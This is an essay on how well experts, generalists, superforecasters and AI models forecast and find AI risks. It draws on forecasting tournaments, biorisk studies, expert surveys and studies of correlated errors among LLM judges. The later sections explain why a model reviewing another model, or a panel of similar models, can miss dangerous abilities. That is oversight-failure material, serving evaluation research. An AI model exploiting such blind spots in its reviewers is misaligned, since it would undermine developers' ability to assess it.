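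The experts were also overconfident. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events they were 90% confident about happened roughly 70% of the time. Such errors grow when a risk has several steps. Suppose experts from three fields each give a different step of a plot a 90% chance of success. If the steps are independent, multiplying these estimates gives the whole plot a 73% chance. If the true chance for each step is 70%, the plot's chance is only 34%.

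Tetlock found that foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily, forecast better than hedgehogs, who apply one big idea everywhere. When a result surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as the rules of probability required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. This finding is part of why people often cite Tetlock's work as a victory for generalists, but the foxes were experts too. A developer can't identify foxes by counting how many fields each person knows, because a virologist who keeps doubting a favourite theory is a fox, and a policy analyst who explains everything by incentives is a hedgehog.

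*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) also warns against reading too much into the experts' poor results. Tetlock had promised them anonymity, and there was no formal competition, so they had little reason to do their best. He also thinks political experts are very good at posing questions and imagining possible futures, but bad at forecasting. This is nearly the reverse of the usual argument for generalists, in which generalists ask the questions and specialists make the estimates.

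### Amateurs who forecast well

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament between five university groups. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers needed a degree but no professional expertise in politics. They forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012, and could revise their answers until each question closed.

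The organisers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 90% chance, and so a 10% chance of not happening, and it does happen, the score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. Forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe.

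Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without training. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Tetlock and colleagues estimated a benefit of about 10% from training and about the same from more engaging work in teams or prediction markets. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added another 35%. In the second year, the project also put the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams of 12. The table gives average Brier scores for that year, where lower is better.

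| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained, working alone** | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| **Trained, in a team** | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| **Superforecasters** | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The teams did surprisingly well, given how badly groups do in hidden-profile experiments, possibly because members never had to agree. They had weeks to exchange articles and arguments on a website, and according to Medical Xpress' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* (2015), they could discuss a question and still submit their forecasts anonymously. Barbara Mellers, who led the research, thinks this protects dissent. A mixed team reviewing an AI model could easily do something similar by discussing the risks together and then submitting separate estimates.

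But the tournament didn't compare generalists with specialists, and it gives some evidence that knowing the subject helps. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found that the best of 743 forecasters were good at spotting patterns, open-minded and quick to revise their forecasts, and that they knew more about politics. The paper gives the example of a question on whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Someone who read that a majority was in favour might have expected a quick vote, unless they also knew how many ways the permanent members of the Security Council have to delay one.

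A review published by the think tank IFP concluded from the few available studies that top forecasters seem only slightly better than experts in the field. The popular claim that the best amateurs beat CIA analysts by 30% comes from comparing a carefully weighted combination of forecasts from thousands of volunteers with a prediction market among analysts, so the method of combining forecasts may explain much of the gap. The analysts also tended to specialise, while the questions covered the whole world. Superforecasters are a poor guide to ordinary generalist reviewers because they were selected for their forecasting results, whereas nobody has measured the accuracy of a well-read policy analyst whom a developer might hire.

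The questions were also much easier to settle than most questions about AI risk. They stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, and each had a deadline and an outcome that anyone could check. Even over these short periods, forecasts were much less accurate at the start than at the end. The questions also named every event, so the forecasters didn't have to think of any themselves.

### Experts and superforecasters on AI

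The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, applied some of the same methods to rarer and more distant events. Its participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. For extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki gives medians of 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, an eightfold difference.

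People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may have been about how dangerous the world is in general. This could distort an estimate that combines two fields. If a pessimistic biologist and a pessimistic security expert each give double the true probability for a different step in a plot, multiplying their figures makes the plot look four times as likely as it is.

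The organisers hoped that discussion would narrow the gap, and they paid participants for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. People very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

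Some participants had simpler explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. Recruitment may also have widened the original gap. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

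In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 of 172 tournament questions that events had settled. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022) had separated three claims that people often confuse: that good forecasters beat the public, that they beat simple models, and that they beat experts. On the settled questions, superforecasters clearly beat the public, but individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend.

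Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

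AI experts may have known something the generalists didn't, but experts also expected more progress than generalists did in climate technology, where progress was slow. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists expect their own fields to move quickly and are right when the field does. If so, a cyber expert's high estimate of a model's future cyber abilities would be weak evidence of those abilities, and a generalist's low estimate would be no more reliable.

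Scoring also works badly for rare events. Suppose that 38 independent events each have a 2% chance of happening, and that one forecaster correctly says 2% every time while another says 0.4%. There is a 46% chance (0.98³⁸) that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0.4% gets the better score. The organisers would need about 1,200 such questions before the accurate forecaster's expected lead was twice its standard error. The rule that nothing changes did well in the real tournament partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

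The institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so the accuracy scores can't show whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth.

### Two opposite mistakes about biology

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

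In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 27 of the 46 experts said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Those two fields are closely related, but the forecast also depended on knowledge of language models. A virologist who had also built language models might have forecast more accurately.

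The forecasts in a follow-up study erred in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the trial in which novices attempted the steps for producing a virus. The table gives the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

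| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Superforecasters** | 8% | 16% |
| **Virologists** | 30% | 40% |
| **All forecasters** | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they knew the work best. A developer that relied on them would have expected far more novices to succeed than did, which counts against the argument that specialists prevent false alarms. The virologists may have found the tasks so routine that they forgot how hard beginners find them, though this is a guess. There were also so few virologists that the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Still, none of the 15 most accurate forecasters across 12 questions was a virologist; 10 were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts.

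Forecasters in the two studies thus expected AI to do well on a virology test later than it did, and to help beginners in a laboratory more than it did. These errors partly cancel in an estimate of the overall risk, so a forecaster could make both and still arrive at a sensible total. A developer should therefore ask for the estimate of each step as well as the final number.

Of the 77 forecasters, 65 answered again after learning the laboratory results and seeing one another's forecasts. Their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 moved noticeably closer together, which four months of argument had failed to achieve, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some may simply have moved towards the others' forecasts. The group also expected its median estimate to rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

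### How 272 experts rank AI risks

Another recent survey of specialists can't be scored yet. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. The experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations carried on as they were.

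The definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, so these figures aren't comparable with the 2022 tournament's. Saeri and colleagues caution that the numbers summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold. The panel's members qualified as AI experts, but given Tetlock's results, their expertise does not guarantee that their probabilities are accurate.

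The figures also can't be added up, because the categories overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they largely described the same disasters, the chance might be little higher than the figure for a single category, such as the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. That category covers deception, persuasion, weapons development and hacking, and an expert who rated it highly might have been thinking of one of these abilities or several. Competition, by contrast, does harm mostly by making developers careless about everything else.

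Experts also rated how vulnerable different parts of the economy are, and finance was among the three most vulnerable for most risks. Together with the high rating for false information, this comes quite close to identifying the risk of the rumour-driven bank run. But no outcome could prove a vulnerability rating wrong, and the rating doesn't show how much more harm the rumours do when the model can also choose which bank to target.

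### A question about two fields at once

Hardly any scored forecasting questions involve a combination of fields. The laboratory trial comes closest, because forecasting its result well required some knowledge of both AI models and laboratory work. Generalists seem to have made the best forecasts. But the trial tested only one use of AI in one field, so it does not show whether generalists or specialists are better at judging how much two abilities increase each other's danger.

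Forecasters could answer conditional questions like those of the Good Judgment Project, which asked about outcomes under each of two conditions. For a pair of abilities, they would estimate the risk with neither, with each alone and with both. Real bank failures are too rare to score these estimates against, so the outcomes would have to come from experiments. For example, researchers could give volunteers play money in simulated banks and spread rumours about the banks. The rumours would be either crude or written by a persuasive model, and would target either a random bank or one the model had picked as weak.

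Suppose that 2% of the banks fail with crude rumours and random targets, 5% with persuasive rumours alone, 6% with chosen targets alone, and 30% with both. The excess from combining the abilities is

30 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 21 percentage points

Someone who predicted 2%, 5%, 6% and 9% would get three of the four answers exactly right but miss the excess entirely. The organisers should therefore score the excess separately and include pairs of abilities that don't interact. Otherwise, a forecaster could do well by predicting a disaster every time.

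Separate specialists, generalists, double specialists and mixed teams could all answer the same questions. Their estimates should be compared with simple rules as well as with one another, because such rules did so well in 2025. Here, adding the separate effects predicts 9% and multiplying them predicts 15%. If a group of reviewers can't beat both rules across a few dozen pairs, a developer has little reason to pay for its estimates, even if the group is good at suggesting what to test.

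Finding questions that both sides accept as a fair test is harder, but there is a precedent. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried ones gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The institute also regularly surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most recent survey, on how soon they expect very capable AI. Such a survey could include a few questions about pairs of abilities, provided somebody ran the experiments to answer them.

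## Can AI models do the cross-domain reviewing?

AI models could also answer questions about pairs of abilities, and they might have an advantage over every kind of human reviewer because a single current model has expert-level knowledge of many fields. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, and it could also explain deposit insurance. Few people specialize in two fields, but a model might serve as a double specialist for any of the 276 pairs of risk categories.

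If AI models can do the cross-domain reviewing, nobody would have to choose between breadth and depth. In the earlier calculation, two specialists who pooled everything they knew caught a two-part risk 83% of the time. A single model with a 90% chance of recognising each half would catch it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), without a meeting in which facts could get lost.

But the questions in a virology test direct the model to the relevant topic, and a reviewer looking for cross-domain risks gets no such help. If the model recognised each half of a risk 50% of the time without a prompt, it would catch the whole risk 25% of the time, like the generalist. High test scores don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

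### Simulated stakeholders

When asked for the risks of an AI system, a model tends to list generic ones such as privacy and bias. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) had a model play many people with a stake in the system, to look for less generic ones. The example was a companion chatbot, which people talk to for company.

The tool starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. In each role, the model suggests who else the chatbot would affect or could be influenced by. The tool merges roles that are nearly the same and repeats the process with the new ones until no more appear or it reaches a set limit. The resulting list included a parent and a clinical pharmacist.

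Next, the tool links each role to the roles it suggested, removing weak links and any that would create loops. The model then lists risks in each role after seeing those from the roles that feed into it. The most successful arrangement was a small-world network, which has tight clusters of related roles and a few links between clusters.

Finally, the tool ranks the risks according to who raised them. One ranking uses betweenness centrality, which measures how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others. Suppose that a developer, a designer and a product manager all have links to one another. The product manager also has a link to a parent, and the parent has one to a teacher. Ignoring the direction of the links, the counts are:

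| | Links | Shortest paths that pass through the role |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | 2 | 0 |
| **Designer** | 2 | 0 |
| **Product manager** | 3 | 4 |
| **Parent** | 2 | 3 |
| **Teacher** | 1 | 0 |

The developer and the parent have two links each, but the other three can reach the teacher only through the parent. A risk's score is the sum of the scores of everyone who raised it, so a risk from both the parent and the product manager scores 7. A risk that only the teacher raised scores 0, however serious it is. The ranking is based on the assumption that people who stand between groups notice what others miss, which is close to the argument for generalists. It would do badly in the bank case if only a depositor at the edge of the network thought of a run.

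### How novel were the risks?

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues used 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners came up with in eight workshops, without a starting list. Five specialists in AI ethics rated the risks, and the table gives their average scores out of five. The combined score covers plausibility, likelihood, severity, usability and how specific the risk is to chatbots.

| | Novelty | Combined score |
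|---|---|---|
| **One model, asked once** | 2.32 | 3.29 |
| **Simulated roles without the network** | 2.98 | 3.72 |
| **Small-world network, ranked by betweenness** | 3.48 | 3.99 |
| **The same network with only the first five roles** | 2.36 | 3.19 |

Novelty scores were about 1.1 points higher with the network than with a single model, and 0.5 points higher than with simulated roles but no network. The raters scored novelty on a three-point scale, which the researchers then rescaled to five points, so the larger gain is only about 0.6 or 0.7 of a point on the original scale.

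Most of that gain seems to come from the longer list of roles. With only the first five roles, the network did hardly better than one model asked once. With the longer list, it scored 3.22 for novelty even when the links were random. A model may have information about banking but seems not to use it unless something prompts it to, such as a bank supervisor on the list.

The scores also don't show that the tool found anything the practitioners had missed, because the researchers evaluated only risks that both the systems and the practitioners had listed. Of the practitioners' 244 risks, 108 had a match. The simulated parent warned that people might rely on the chatbot so much that it held back their social lives. This risk got the top novelty rating, although the practitioners had already listed social alienation from overreliance and earlier research had documented the harm.

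### Giving people a different list

A second experiment tested whether the tool's output helped people think of more risks. Zhou and colleagues recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and divided them into 11 teams. Five teams read a list of risks from the practitioners, and six read an equally long list from the network. Each team then started with the chatbot's immediate effects and repeatedly asked what would happen next.

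| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | Network's list |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate effects** | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| **Second-order effects** | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| **Third-order effects** | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| **Total** | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The extra ideas all came from the later steps, which is encouraging for those worried about cascades. But 11 teams is a very small sample. If totals varied by about five risks from team to team, the standard error of the difference would be about three, and chance could plausibly explain a gap of 5.5.

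It is also unclear which kinds of risk increased. The researchers list systemic, human-computer interaction and environmental risks in the abstract, but replace "environmental" with "socioeconomic" in the introduction. Their results combine environmental and socioeconomic risks in one category, which averaged 5.6 risks per team with the network's list and 2.4 with the practitioners'. Without a breakdown, readers can't tell whether environmental risks increased. "Systemic" seems to refer to the second- and third-order effects. Failures of the AI system itself increased most, from none to 3.5, but the researchers don't mention this in the abstract or introduction.

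The researchers write that teams with the practitioners' list were ahead only on privacy and security, by 1.5 to 1.0, which is hard to reconcile with the totals. The categories with published figures, including human-computer interaction (8.2 against 6.0), add up to 18.3 of the 21.1 risks for teams with the network's list and 9.9 of the 15.6 for teams with the practitioners' list. That leaves 2.8 and 5.7, so the teams with the practitioners' list must have been ahead in at least one other category, unless the researchers left some risks unclassified or counted some more than once.

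The lists probably influenced the teams as well. The network's list had ten technical risks and the practitioners' had six, including data breaches and privacy problems. The network's risks were also more concrete. It is easier to say what might happen after someone takes medicine incorrectly than what follows from "difficulties in legislating effectively". A practitioner who rewrote the original list in plainer words might have achieved some of the same benefit, though this is a guess.

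Nobody measured whether the extra five or six risks per team were real. The raters judged plausibility, and the team experiment counted ideas. The study also covered only one use of one kind of chatbot and did not examine combinations of dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model. Zhou and colleagues recommend the tool only as preparation for discussions among people, and warn against giving its output to regulators in place of real testimony. A simulated pharmacist may still be an improvement for red teams that never work with anyone outside computer science, like those of the practitioners interviewed in 2026.

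### A medical test with known answers

Medicine has a much better record of checking whether an AI system is right. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study that appeared in *Science* in October. The company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians who could use reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

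KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system simulates a panel of clinical experts, who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revise their ideas as results arrive. This is closer to reviewing an AI model than a multiple-choice exam is, because the system has to work out for itself which facts matter.

However, the study compared AI only with generalists. 박 (2026) notes in the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, and neither took part. According to the same report, physicians scored 22% without reference materials, so looking things up seems to have added about 14 percentage points. Advice from a specialist might have added more.

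The simulated panel may also have contributed less to the improvement than the models behind it. According to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, the study's data suggest that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's coordination added further gains. A developer that wants an AI reviewer might therefore do better to start with the best model available than to design a complex committee of simulated experts.

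Diagnosis is easier than open-ended risk finding. Somebody has already noticed that the patient is ill, and each test narrows the possible explanations. The researchers also had an expected diagnosis for every case, which let them score the answers. In the bank case nothing has gone wrong yet, and a reviewer who finds one danger can't tell whether there are others. A closer medical equivalent would be to give the system a healthy person's records and ask what might go wrong if that person started two new medicines and a new job in the same month.

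Even in medicine, a correct diagnosis is only part of the task. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans to test how well the system prioritises emergency patients at a Boston hospital.

### Several models with the same blind spots

A developer could try to cover one model's gaps by asking models from several companies. This works only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would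 probably also agree more often than chance. But more accurate models' errors coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies, so a panel of better models may be less varied.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

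k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. For human annotators on three sets of questions, the figure ranged from 4.0 to 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member, at 71.8%.

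Judging pairs of sentences is a narrow task, and only one model has to mention a danger for the search to find it, so several models could still find more dangers than one. The correlation between models matters more when a developer treats their agreement as a sign that the search is complete. A developer using the ecologists' method would conclude that little is left to find even if the models shared a large blind spot, and the same is true with human reviewers.

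Some evidence suggests that models also resemble one another on open-ended tasks, which are closer to risk finding. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's answers. A group of people from varied backgrounds might therefore cover more ground than a group of models, even if each model knows more than any of the people.

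### When one model reviews another

The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers to mark the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Some judges especially overrated models from their own company. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong. A developer that uses an older model to assess a newer one could therefore underestimate the newer one's dangerous abilities.

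It is sometimes harmless for the reviewing model and the model under review to lack the same knowledge. If neither can tell a weak bank from a strong one, the model under review can't help an attacker choose a target. The risk is more serious when both models have the ability but neither identifies it as dangerous, or when a user supplies the missing knowledge. The risk from user-supplied knowledge is easy to overlook because a test of the model alone would find no problem.

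Automated red teaming, in which models search for ways to make another model fail, has a related limitation. Zhou and colleagues consider it very effective at finding technical exploits but observe that it relies on threats people have already defined. An automated attacker told to test manipulation might produce thousands of rumours without identifying which bank they could bring down.

A developer could instead have a model examine every pair of risk categories, but someone would then have to judge the results. If the model proposed five scenarios for each of the 276 pairs, an expert who spent an hour on each of the 1,380 scenarios would need about 35 working weeks. Examining the 2,024 groups of three in the same way would add 10,120 scenarios.

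Models could help sort the scenarios, but they may share preferences as well as blind spots. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had medium-sized models score 142 applications from 1994 for Swedish medical fellowships. On average, the models' scores correlated at 0.34 with one another but only 0.22 with the experts' average scores. The highest correlation with the experts' scores, 0.33, was about 56% of the correlation between human reviewers. It came from a model given only titles and summaries, so detailed reading can't explain it. The applications were old and the models were not the strongest available, but the gap between 0.34 and 0.22 is a reason not to mistake agreement among models for accuracy.

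Sandström and Thelwall also describe a cautious way to use such scores. The research funder La Caixa uses a model to pick out the weakest proposals, which two human experts then review quickly. The funder rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts also consider it weak. This process reduced the number of reviews only slightly. A developer that did the same with risk scenarios would save less time than one that trusted the model, but it would never dismiss a danger based on the model's score alone.

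Models have one advantage over people as experimental subjects. Experts can't forget a danger that is now well known, just as Fischhoff's participants couldn't set aside an outcome they had learned, but researchers could use an older model whose training data ended before anyone published the weakness in DNA-order screening. They would give it separate descriptions of protein-design software and screening tools, mixed with descriptions of many unrelated systems, and see whether it connected the two. They would also have to count its other proposals, because a model that suggested every possible pair would be certain to include the right one.
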